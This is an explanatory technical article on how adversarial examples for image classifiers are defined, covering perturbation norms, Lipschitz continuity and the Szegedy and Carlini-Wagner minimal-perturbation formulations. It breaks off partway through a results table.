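# How adversarial examples are defined: minimal perturbations, hidden assumptions and the demand for smoothness

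## What an adversarial example is, and the mathematics needed to define one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label. The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, moving each pixel value up or down by 0.007, and gave the result to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. According to KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019), the network's answer changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%. The two pictures look the same. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out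 that the change is so small that saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase it.

The term dates from a year earlier, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, altered a set of photographs so that the network AlexNet classified them all as "ostrich". They also compared their computed changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Computed changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, so ordinary testing on noisy pictures does not reveal the problem.

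Measuring or preventing such failures requires first deciding which changed inputs count. A common measure, which Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call robust accuracy in *Lipschitz Thinking*, is the share of inputs that a model labels correctly and keeps labelling the same way under every change up to a stated size. At size zero this is ordinary accuracy. It cannot rise as the size grows, so the same model can score very well or very badly depending on the size chosen and how size is measured. The field has not agreed on a definition of "adversarial example" either. Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the term had no standard accepted definition, and he preferred one that does not require the change to be small: any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. He counted his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged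 only as "material".

### The classifier, its scores and its loss

A greyscale image of h by w pixels is a list of hw numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour image has three such numbers per pixel. We write x for the list and n for its length. A classifier is a function f that takes x and returns one of k labels.

Inside a neural network the label comes last. The network first computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁(x), …, z_k(x), and f(x) is the class with the highest one. A further step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities:

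p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k))

Suppose the logits for panda, gibbon and bus are 2, 1 and −1. The softmax converts them to probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The softmax never changes the ranking, so the label is the same with or without it.

The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the next highest, here 2 − 1 = 1. When the margin is zero, the top two classes tie, and the inputs where this happens form the decision boundary. The loss is a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. In the example, it is 0.35 if the picture shows a panda and 1.35 if it shows a gibbon.

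Researchers use "the loss surface" in two senses, because the loss depends on both the input x and the network's parameters θ, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, compare the two. Training lowers the loss by changing θ with the data fixed, while an attack raises the loss by changing x with θ fixed. The parameter loss surface and the input loss surface can have very different shapes at the same values of x and θ. For example, if a toy network multiplies its one pixel by its one parameter, and the pixel is 0.001 and the parameter is 1000, the output has slope 0.001 with respect to the parameter and slope 1000 with respect to the pixel. Evidence that training ended in a flat region of the parameter loss surface is therefore not evidence that small changes to the picture are harmless, since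 adversarial examples are found by moving along the input loss surface.

### Measuring the size of a change

Let r be the perturbation, the list of numbers that someone adds to x to get the changed input x + r. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, name three measures of its size in wide use. L0 counts the changed pixels. L2 is Euclidean length, √(r₁² + … + r_n²). L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. (L0 is a norm only by courtesy, since doubling r leaves it where it was.) Here is an image of three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.6), with three possible perturbations:

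| Perturbation r | Changed image x + r | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.8, 0.9) | 3 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| (0, 0, −0.6) | (0.2, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The smallest change is a different row under each norm, and the norms differ more as the number of pixels grows. In a digit image of 784 pixels, moving every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, because √784 is 28. Sizes reported in different papers may not be directly comparable either. Szegedy and colleagues divided the L2 length by √n, so their 0.058 is an L2 length of about 1.6.

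### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

Let g be any function of the image with numerical output, for instance one logit. It is continuous at x if, whatever output tolerance τ someone names, there is a budget ε on the input that keeps the output within it:

for every τ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that ‖r‖ ≤ ε implies |g(x + r) − g(x)| ≤ τ

The tolerance is chosen first and the budget second, and the condition does not guarantee that the budget will be large enough to be useful.

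Uniform continuity also requires the same budget to work for every x. The function x² on the whole number line is continuous but not uniformly continuous. A change of 0.01 in x moves the output by about 0.02 at x = 1 and by about 20 at x = 1000. For images the distinction disappears, because pixel values stay between 0 and 1, and every continuous function on such a bounded box (with its edges included) is uniformly continuous.

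The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

|g(x + r) − g(x)| ≤ L‖r‖ for all x and r

If such a number L exists, the function is uniformly continuous and a budget of τ/L is always safe. Not every uniformly continuous function has a finite L, however. The square root is uniformly continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but it has no finite L there because its slope at 0 is infinite.

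For a differentiable function, the Lipschitz constant L is given by the gradient where the function is steepest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) uses this to estimate how far an input is from the nearest adversarial example. It also uses a local constant, which covers only the neighbourhood of one input and can be much smaller than the global one. Both constants depend on the norm used to measure changes to the input. If a score is the sum of 784 pixels, each with weight 0.1, its constant is 2.8 under L2 and 78.4 under L∞.

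Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. Attention layers, which are the core of language models, are an exception because their derivative grows without limit as the input grows. If the inputs are pixel values in a bounded range, even attention has a finite constant, though it may be huge.

All this holds for the logits but not for the label, which jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary and so is not continuous there. Brau and colleagues therefore use "Lipschitz classifier" to mean one whose logits are Lipschitz. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that if the logits are continuous and one is strictly the highest at x, the label cannot change within some distance of x. Practically every picture, including the panda, has such a safe distance, but the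 distance is too short to be reassuring.

That distance depends on the margin relative to the slope, so neither the margin nor the Lipschitz constant determines it alone. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1000 makes both 1000 times larger but doesn't change any picture's label or distance from the boundary. Brau and colleagues therefore warn that a large margin gives no information about robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also known to be small.

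### Three things people call "smooth"

People who ask for a smooth model may want its output not to jump (continuity), its output not to change fast (a small gradient, hence a small L), or its gradient not to change fast from point to point (low curvature). Mathematicians often use "smooth" to mean that derivatives exist, but the confusion in this literature is mostly among the first three meanings.

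The function f(x) = 1000x shows that continuity, steepness and curvature are different properties. It is continuous everywhere, with budget τ/1000 for tolerance τ. It is also steep, since changing the input by 0.001 changes the output by 1. But it has no curvature, because its gradient is 1000 at every point. It would therefore pass as perfectly smooth on a test for curvature but fail a test for steepness.

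The opposite case is 0.001·sin(1000x), a very fine ripple. Its slope never exceeds 1, so it is not steep, but the slope swings from 1 to −1 within a distance of about 0.003. Real networks combine the two cases. Many use the function max(0, x), known as ReLU, which makes them piecewise linear, as Mądry and colleagues observe. Their graphs consist of flat sheets that meet at creases. The curvature is zero within a sheet, where the slope can take any value, and the gradient changes abruptly at a crease.

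The looseness dates back to Szegedy and colleagues, who wrote in their abstract that networks learn "fairly discontinuous" mappings. Yet later in the same paper they computed a finite Lipschitz bound for each layer of AlexNet, and a function with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous. The predicted label does jump, but that is true of every classifier. A charitable reading is that they meant the network's output changes steeply with its input.

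### The letters

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | perturbation: the vector added to x |
| ε | budget: the largest allowed size of r, in a stated norm |
| τ | output tolerance: the largest accepted change in the output |
| ρ(x) | minimal distance: from x to the nearest input that the model labels differently |
| L | Lipschitz constant |

Papers use ε and δ differently, so a reader who carries a formula from one to another can easily reverse its meaning. Textbooks on continuity write ε for the output tolerance and δ for the input distance. Adversarial research uses ε for the input, and some of it uses δ for the output. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, defines "ε-δ-standard robustness" this way and identifies it with continuity. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) uses the two symbols in the same way. In *Robustness of Neural Networks*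 (2019), δ applies to the input and ε is a probability. In other papers, δ is the perturbation itself.

### Where the definitions part

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) gives a working definition that, in this notation, requires ‖r‖ ≤ ε and f(x + r) ≠ y, where y is the true label of x. Most of the disputes are about some part of this definition.

The definition depends on how distance is measured. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and Goodfellow's figures for digits show how large the mismatch can be. He compared images of a 4 and a 9 that are 2.83 apart in L2. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 farther than that, by 4.8, yet it is still a 4. An L2 limit large enough to allow this harmless noise therefore also allows a change of digit.

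Definitions also differ in what they compare the model's answer with. The November 2026 line uses the truth. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) uses the model's earlier answer, requiring f(x + r) ≠ f(x). This needs no knowledge of the truth, so it also counts a change from a wrong answer to the right one. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) asks whether the original is the adversarial example if the model misreads it but reads its neighbour correctly. Medical imaging work such as *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) also requires the observer's reading of the image to be the same before and after the perturbation. The true label of x + r usually comes from human judgement (the "oracle"), and the one-line definition assumes that this label is still y.

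The remaining dispute is whether these models lack smoothness. Szegedy and colleagues presented their finding as the failure of a smoothness assumption, that inputs very close to a training image will get the same class as that image. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. If they are right, a network could have no curvature, like the function 1000x, and still mistake a panda for a gibbon. Demanding smoothness would then help only if it meant requiring a gentler slope relative to the margin.

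## The first formal definition: the nearest image with another label

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Someone picks an image x and a target label l, such as "ostrich", and looks for the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The first condition requires the network to give the changed image the target label. The second, known as a box constraint, keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. D(x, l) denotes the resulting image x + r, the closest image to x that the network labels l. If several images are equally close, D(x, l) can be any one of them. If the network already gives x the label l, then r = 0, so only the other labels are interesting.

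The minimal distance ρ(x) is the length of the shortest r found by solving the problem for every other label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) dropped the target label and defined an adversarial perturbation as the smallest r that changes the network's label. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) restated the 2013 problem for any p-norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) still measures robustness with a version of the problem, in which the solution is the smallest perturbation that leads to any label but the true one.

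The 2013 problem does not include the true label, a human viewer or an upper limit on the size of r. It has a solution for practically any network that ever outputs "ostrich". For a perfect classifier, the solution would be a picture that really looks like an ostrich. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish an adversarial example from an image whose subject has actually changed. The 2013 results were surprising because r was so small.

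### A linear classifier, worked by hand

For a linear classifier, the problem has an exact solution. Suppose a classifier computes a score s(x) = w·x + b for a 784-pixel digit image and labels it "4" if the score is positive and "9" if it is negative. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, the image's score is 0.5, and we ignore the limits on pixel values.

To reach the decision boundary, r has to lower the score by 0.5. The shortest route under L2 runs straight against the weights, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give it as

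r = −(s(x) / ‖w‖₂²) w

The length of w is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28, so the boundary lies at an L2 distance of 0.5/0.28 = 1.79. For the L∞ distance, we divide by the sum of the absolute weights instead, which is 784 × 0.01 = 7.84, and get 0.5/7.84 = 0.064. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives the general rule that the distance in the p-norm is |s(x)|/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Here the same perturbation is the shortest in both norms because all the weights have the same size. With unequal weights, the L2 solution moves the heavily weighted pixels most, while the L∞ solution moves every pixel by the same amount. The two labels tie at the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens its final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

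A change of 0.064 per pixel is faint, but the 784 changes add up because they all move the score in the same direction. Changing one pixel from black to white would move the score by only 0.01, so an attacker would need to change at least 50 pixels this way. If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.064 at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.018, which is 1/28 of the shift needed.

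The same scale appears in untrained networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, note that a linear classifier with random weights needs a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√n, where n is the number of pixels. For 784 pixels, this is about 1/28 of the image's length, up to a constant factor. They proved that, under mild conditions, the same order is enough for random convolutional networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions. A single step along the gradient changes the label with a probability of at least 95%. An untrained network has learned nothing about the picture, so "adversarial example" in this result can only mean a nearby image with another label.

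### Why the problem is hard for a network

In a trained network, the images with label l do not lie on one side of a flat boundary. Their region can bend or split into separate pieces, so a search may settle on an image that is closer to the original than its neighbours are, but not the closest of all. The label also doesn't help the search choose a direction, because it stays constant until the search crosses a boundary.

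Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, pointed out that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier, so the shape of the allowed region does not guarantee that a locally smallest perturbation is the smallest overall. The difficulty is mild for a linear classifier because the distance to each competing class can be computed separately and the shortest chosen, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do.

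ReLU networks allow no such shortcut in general. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has a differently labelled input within a given distance is NP-complete, with or without a target label. No known fast method solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and finding one for any such problem would give fast methods for all of them. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, so a fast way to decide whether some nearby input changes the label would also decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Approximating the distance can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, for the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of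 roughly ln n for a network of n neurons, unless P = NP.

Exact checking can remain hard even when the weights are not finely tuned. Soltanalian (2026) proved this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, using networks with one hidden layer and four ReLUs for each clause of a formula. Before noise is added, the highest output of such a network over all allowed inputs is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. When random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight, no exact checker can be fast on average over the noise for every such network, under the standard assumption that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems. All these theorems concern the worst case, and Soltanalian states that his does not show that typical trained networks are hard to check.

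### The penalty method and its constant

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and solved

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss for the target label changes gradually, unlike the label itself, so it has a gradient that a search can follow. Szegedy and colleagues used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates curvature from the gradients of its recent steps and keeps the pixels within their limits. The positive constant c sets how heavily distance is penalized. Each value of c yields one perturbation, and an outer search looks for the best c. According to Szegedy and colleagues, this procedure would give the exact D(x, l) if the loss were convex, but for a neural network it gives an approximation.

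They describe the outer search as one for the "minimum" c at which the changed image gets the target label. With c multiplying the distance, this is the wrong way round. The linear classifier shows why, if its score is the gap between the logits of "4" and "9" and the target is "9":

| c | L2 distance moved | Score afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.6 | −3.30 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 3.9 | −0.59 | 9 |
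| 0.13 | 2.3 | −0.14 | 9 |
| 0.139 | 1.84 | −0.01 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 4 |

Every c below 0.14 succeeds, so there is no smallest one, and very small values lead to needlessly distant images. The closest success comes from the largest c that still works. This holds for any loss, provided the solver finds the true minimum each time. Suppose c₁ < c₂, and let the two solutions have distances d₁ and d₂ and losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. Each solution is the best one for its own constant, so

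c₁d₁ + ℓ₁ ≤ c₁d₂ + ℓ₂ and c₂d₂ + ℓ₂ ≤ c₂d₁ + ℓ₁

Adding the two lines gives (c₂ − c₁)(d₂ − d₁) ≤ 0. Since c₂ > c₁, it follows that d₂ ≤ d₁, so increasing c never makes the perturbation longer.

"Minimum" would be correct if the constant multiplied the loss instead, as it does in Tabacof and Valle's setup. They start with a tiny constant, double it until the attack succeeds, and then repeatedly halve the interval between the last failure and the first success. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the mistake by keeping c on the distance while describing a search through "increasingly large" values until an adversarial example appears. Carlini and Wagner avoid it by asking for the c that yields the closest adversarial example. They also square the distance, which ensures that the image always moves at least a little. With the plain L2 distance, any c above about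 0.17 leaves the image in the table where it was.

The slip is probably only in the wording, since the distances that Szegedy and colleagues reported are short. These distances are still upper bounds on the true minimum, because finding one image across the boundary does not rule out a closer one. Scionis and colleagues note that this is true of all such searches. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the penalty method with DeepFool on four small networks, and DeepFool's perturbations were between 4% and 23% shorter on average.

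### The assumption about tiny changes

We can call D(x, l) a mistake only if we have reason to think that the true label has not changed. Szegedy and colleagues approached this through generalisation. Researchers had credited deep networks with the ability to generalise across photographs of one object from different viewpoints, even when the pixels differ greatly. This presupposes that networks can do something easier, which is to classify correctly the images very close to a training image. Szegedy and colleagues call this ability local generalisation and found it missing. They expected networks to have it because imperceptible changes to an image "do not normally change the underlying class". In their introduction, they claim more strongly that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image".

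That remark introduces two assumptions without proof: that a perturbation r with a small L2 norm is imperceptible, and that an imperceptible perturbation preserves the true label. The second is fairly safe if the oracle is a person looking at the picture, because someone who cannot tell two pictures apart has little reason to label them differently. The first is an empirical claim about the L2 norm. Szegedy and colleagues did not test it on human viewers, though they did print examples picked strictly at random so that readers could judge for themselves.

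Ten years later, Marro and Lombardi wrote that a definition of this kind simplifies human perception but is adequate when ε is small enough. Neither they nor Szegedy and colleagues say how small ε must be.

Serban and colleagues question whether the perturbation needs to be minimal. They argue that a machine cannot tell a small change from a large one and that in many applications no person is watching, so an attacker gains little from finding the smallest change. They accept that minimal perturbations matter for measuring robustness, meaning how much perturbation a network tolerates.

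### How short the perturbations were

Szegedy and colleagues report the size of a perturbation as "distortion", the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the L2 length divided by √n. On 64 photographs, the average distortion needed to fool AlexNet was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. AlexNet's input has 150,528 numbers, so this corresponds to an L2 length of about 2.5. They also attached a car detector to QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images, and made it miss cars it had recognised.

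For handwritten digits they compared six models. The last column converts their distortions to L2 lengths by multiplying by 28:

| Model | Test error | Average distortion | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.74 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.80 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.92 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.62 |
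| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.82 |
| Autoencoder features, linear output | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.41 |

Weight decay is a training penalty on large weights. The deep networks make far fewer errors on ordinary digits than the linear classifiers do, but they are about as easy to fool as the most accurate linear classifier, with distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 compared with its 0.062. A linear score has no curvature, so adversarial examples do not require a complicated function.

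The lengths in the table also make the assumption about tiny changes harder to defend. Goodfellow's images of a 4 and a 9 were 2.83 apart in L2. The average perturbation for the linear model with the strongest weight decay is longer than that, and the averages for the two deep networks are more than half that distance. This does not show that any of the changed digits became a different digit, because the direction of a change matters as well as its length.

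Random noise was much less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, 51% of the digits still got the right label. Such noise has an L2 length of about 28, which is 17 times the 1.62 that was enough to defeat the smaller deep network on every image. They describe the noisy digits as hardly readable, so the classifier still gives the original label to some images that a person might not be able to read. They took this as a sign that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" that random sampling seldom hits, but the linear classifier above is just as insensitive to noise, and it has a flat boundary with no such pockets.

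### Transfer to other networks

A nearest image is computed for one particular network and might depend on accidents of that network's training, so Szegedy and colleagues tested each model's adversarial digits on the other models. The network with 100-unit layers misclassified 20.3% of the digits computed for the network with 200-unit layers, and the larger network misclassified 6.6% of those computed for the smaller one. Neither network had misclassified any of the original training digits. Some of the other error rates are not evidence that the adversarial changes transferred. The linear model with the strongest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the smaller network's digits, but it had already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered ones.

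They also split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. Networks A and B learned from the first half and had different layer sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. They then altered test digits to fool A and gave them to B and C:

| Test digits | Errors of B (same data) | Errors of C (other data) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Closest successful change for A (distortion 0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
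| Same direction, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The closest examples barely transfer to a network trained on other data, while those with enlarged perturbations transfer well. The definition makes this likely, because the nearest image with another label lies just past A's boundary. If C's boundary is slightly farther out, C still classifies that image correctly. The two networks mainly share the direction in which the boundary is close. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) supports this reading with measurements showing that different models' boundaries lie at similar distances from an image along adversarial directions. Although transfer is common, the paper also describes a variant of the digit data on which examples fail to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

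*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) later tested networks that had less in common, having learned disjoint sets of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the attack steered images towards "train" in the first network, networks without that class misclassified 60.8% of them on average, and labelled 44.8% "large vehicle". Steering towards "boat" instead produced "large vehicle" only 6.3% of the time.

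Attacks designed to transfer to other networks no longer look for the nearest image. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, let every pixel value change by up to 16/255, or 0.063, and raise the loss as far as possible within that limit. In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a basic attack that takes repeated gradient steps fooled ResNet-50, the network it was computed on, 99.6% of the time. The same images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, which is built from attention layers, 7.5% of the time. A newer attack, GRA, raised those two rates to 84.6% and 46.3%.

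## Carlini and Wagner's version, and how close attacks come to the true minimum

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner returned to the nearest-image problem. They left the problem almost unchanged but replaced most of the method for solving it. Their version is

minimise D(x, x + r) subject to C(x + r) = t and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here D is a distance (L0, L2 or L∞), C is the classifier and t is the target label. Carlini and Wagner write C*(x) for the correct label of x and require t to differ from it. Unlike the 2013 problem, this one includes the true label of x. It doesn't include the true label of x + r, so it still assumes that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged.

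The problem has solutions even for an image with no true label. Carlini and Wagner started from a completely black picture, which their digit network classified as a 1, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it each of the other labels. They succeeded for every digit under all three norms, and none of the resulting pictures looks like the digit the network assigned to it.

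The distance depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report it for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one. If the network labels x correctly, the distance for the easiest target is an estimate of ρ(x), the distance to the nearest image with a different label. Otherwise, the easiest wrong label is the one the network already gives, and the distance is zero.

### Replacing the label condition with a function

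The label condition provides no gradient to guide a search, so Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for a function f that is at most zero exactly when the model predicts the target label. In the table, p_t is the target's probability and "loss" is its cross-entropy, −ln p_t. The highest probability among the other labels minus p_t is q, and g is the same difference in logits, so both are positive when another label scores higher than the target. Softplus(a) is ln(1 + eᵃ), a smooth approximation of max(a, 0).

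| Function | Formula as printed | At most zero exactly when the target wins? |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 − loss | No, it runs backwards |
| f₂ | max(q, 0) | Yes |
| f₃ | softplus(q) − ln 2 | Yes |
| f₄ | max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | Only in one direction |
| f₅ | −ln(2p_t − 2) | No, it has no value |
| f₆ | max(g, 0) | Yes |
| f₇ | softplus(g) − ln 2 | Yes |

(A tie counts as a win here.) The printed f₁ is negative when the target's probability is low. At 1%, the loss is 4.6 and f₁ is −3.6, so minimising f₁ would push that probability towards zero. The printed f₅ takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive because a probability cannot exceed 1. The obvious repairs are loss − ln 2 for f₁ and −ln(2p_t) for f₅, but these are the same function. Carlini and Wagner report different results for f₁ and f₅, so at least one repair doesn't match what they ran.

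Even when repaired, f₁ and f₅ share a weakness with f₄. All three reach zero only when the target class has a probability of at least 50%, which is sufficient for the classifier to choose it but not necessary. For example, a target with 40% is chosen over two other classes with 30% each, yet f₄ is still 0.1.

With f chosen, the label condition becomes a penalty:

minimise D(x, x + r) + c·f(x + r) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

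The constant c now multiplies f instead of the distance, so a larger c puts more weight on reaching the target.

### Why the logit difference works better than cross-entropy

On handwritten digits with random targets, f₁ and f₆ both succeeded on every image, but the logit difference f₆ gave perturbations about 20% shorter, with an average L2 distance of 3.47 compared with 4.35 for f₁. With f₂, f₃ and f₄, many searches found no adversarial example. These three depend on probabilities, and the target's probability barely changes as its logit rises while the target is far behind. If the target's logit trails its only rival's by 10, its probability is about 0.000045, and raising the logit by 0.1 adds less than 0.000005 to it. The same increase lowers g by 0.1, however far behind the target is.

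Cross-entropy has a different problem. According to Carlini and Wagner, gradient descent can keep lowering it by moving much farther from the original, and so finds adversarial examples that are "very strong, but very distant". The linear classifier from the previous section shows how this happens. Its image is a "4" with a logit gap of 0.5, and the boundary with "9" lies at an L2 distance of 1.79. Minimising ‖r‖₂² + c·f gives these distances:

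| c | Distance with f₆ | Distance with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 1.46 |
| 26 | 1.79 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 4.48 |
| 1000 | 1.79 | 10.69 |

Once the target's score matches the highest other score, f₆ is zero and moving farther can't lower it, so every c above 12.8 gives the exact answer. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's probability rises from 50% towards 100%, so it gives the exact answer only at one value of c, about 25.5. A rough search for c is therefore enough for f₆ but not for cross-entropy.

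Overshooting is probably only part of the explanation. With only two classes, cross-entropy minus ln 2 is the same function as f₇. Since f₇ did almost as well as f₆ in the experiments, a careful search for c can apparently remove much of the overshoot. Another advantage of the logit gap is that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the path to the adversarial example, so a single c can suit the whole path.

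### Does a suitable c always exist?

Carlini and Wagner state that the penalised problem is equivalent to the original one, meaning that for some c > 0 the two have the same best solution. Whether this is true depends on f and the network.

Let D* be the smallest distance at which the target wins. The penalised problem has the right solution only if no image short of the target region does better, which means that

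D* ≤ D(x, x + r) + c·f(x + r), or equivalently c ≥ (D* − D(x, x + r)) / f(x + r)

for every such image. A finite c can satisfy this only if the ratio on the right has an upper limit. The danger lies close to the boundary, where f and the distance saved both shrink to zero.

For f₆ and a ReLU network, the limit exists under L2 and L∞. The logit gap is made of finitely many linear pieces. On a piece that touches the target region, f₆ rises at a fixed rate as the image moves away from that region, so it shrinks no faster than the distance saved. On any other piece, f₆ stays above some positive number. The claim is therefore correct for the combination Carlini and Wagner mainly used.

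For a network with smooth activations, there may be no value of c that gives the exact solution. Suppose an image has one pixel, which is raised from 0 to r, and the logit gap is (0.5 − r)³. The network assigns the target class once r reaches 0.5, but the gap is almost flat there. For any c, stopping slightly short of 0.5 therefore reduces the distance term by more than it increases the penalty. The shortfall is about 1/√(3c), or 0.0006 when c is a million, which hardly matters in practice.

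The claim can fail more seriously with cross-entropy. Suppose that the choice comes down to three images:

| Image | Squared distance | Target's probability | Loss − ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10% | 1.61 |
| A | 1.0 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 1.1 | 91% | −0.60 |

The solution to the constrained problem is A, the nearest image classified as the target. In the penalised problem, A has a lower objective than the original only if c is at least 0.62, and a lower objective than B only if c is at most 0.17, so no value of c makes A the solution. With f₆, A and B both have a penalty of zero, so A has a lower objective than B for every c, and a lower objective than the original once c is large enough.

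All of this assumes that the solver finds the true minimum of the penalised problem, which gradient descent does not guarantee. When Carlini and Wagner varied c for f₆, the attack rarely succeeded with c below about 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the images it found were farther from the original. In theory, a larger c should not make the result worse with f₆. It probably does because f then almost entirely determines the first steps, which send the search down a poor path. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works.

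### Keeping the pixels valid

Many gradient methods, including Adam, the one Carlini and Wagner use, have no built-in way to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. They get around this by changing variables. Instead of searching over r, they search over a new list of numbers w and set

x_i + r_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays in range for any w, and the box constraint is no longer needed. But the search moves slowly near black and white. If a pixel has value v, its rate of change with respect to w is 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only 0.002 for a pixel at 0.001. A pixel that is exactly black would need an infinite w.

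Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the last step is to round each pixel value to the nearest one. If rounding undoes the attack, a greedy search changes one pixel value at a time until the image fools the network again. Earlier researchers had mostly ignored rounding because their attacks made larger changes, and it rarely matters when pixels move by 0.1. It matters a great deal for the shortest perturbations on photographs. The average untargeted attack on the ImageNet network had an L2 length of 0.32, and each image has 268,203 colour values. Spread evenly, that would be about a sixth of one brightness step per value, which rounding alone would erase. Carlini and Wagner's reported success rates all include rounding.

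The L2 attack restarts from several random points near the original to reduce the risk of settling on a local minimum. These restarts shortened the perturbations by 12% on average.

The other two norms need further adjustments. The L∞ norm penalises only the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows, and then swaps them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fit beneath it. L0 has no useful gradient, so they run the L2 attack repeatedly and each time freeze the pixel that contributes least. They stop when the attack fails with the remaining pixels. They describe the resulting set as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", since a different, smaller set might also have worked.

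### The distances they found

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet. Their attacks succeeded on every image under every norm. These are the average L2 distances, with DeepFool's untargeted attack for comparison:

| Images | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | DeepFool |
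|---|---|---|---|---|
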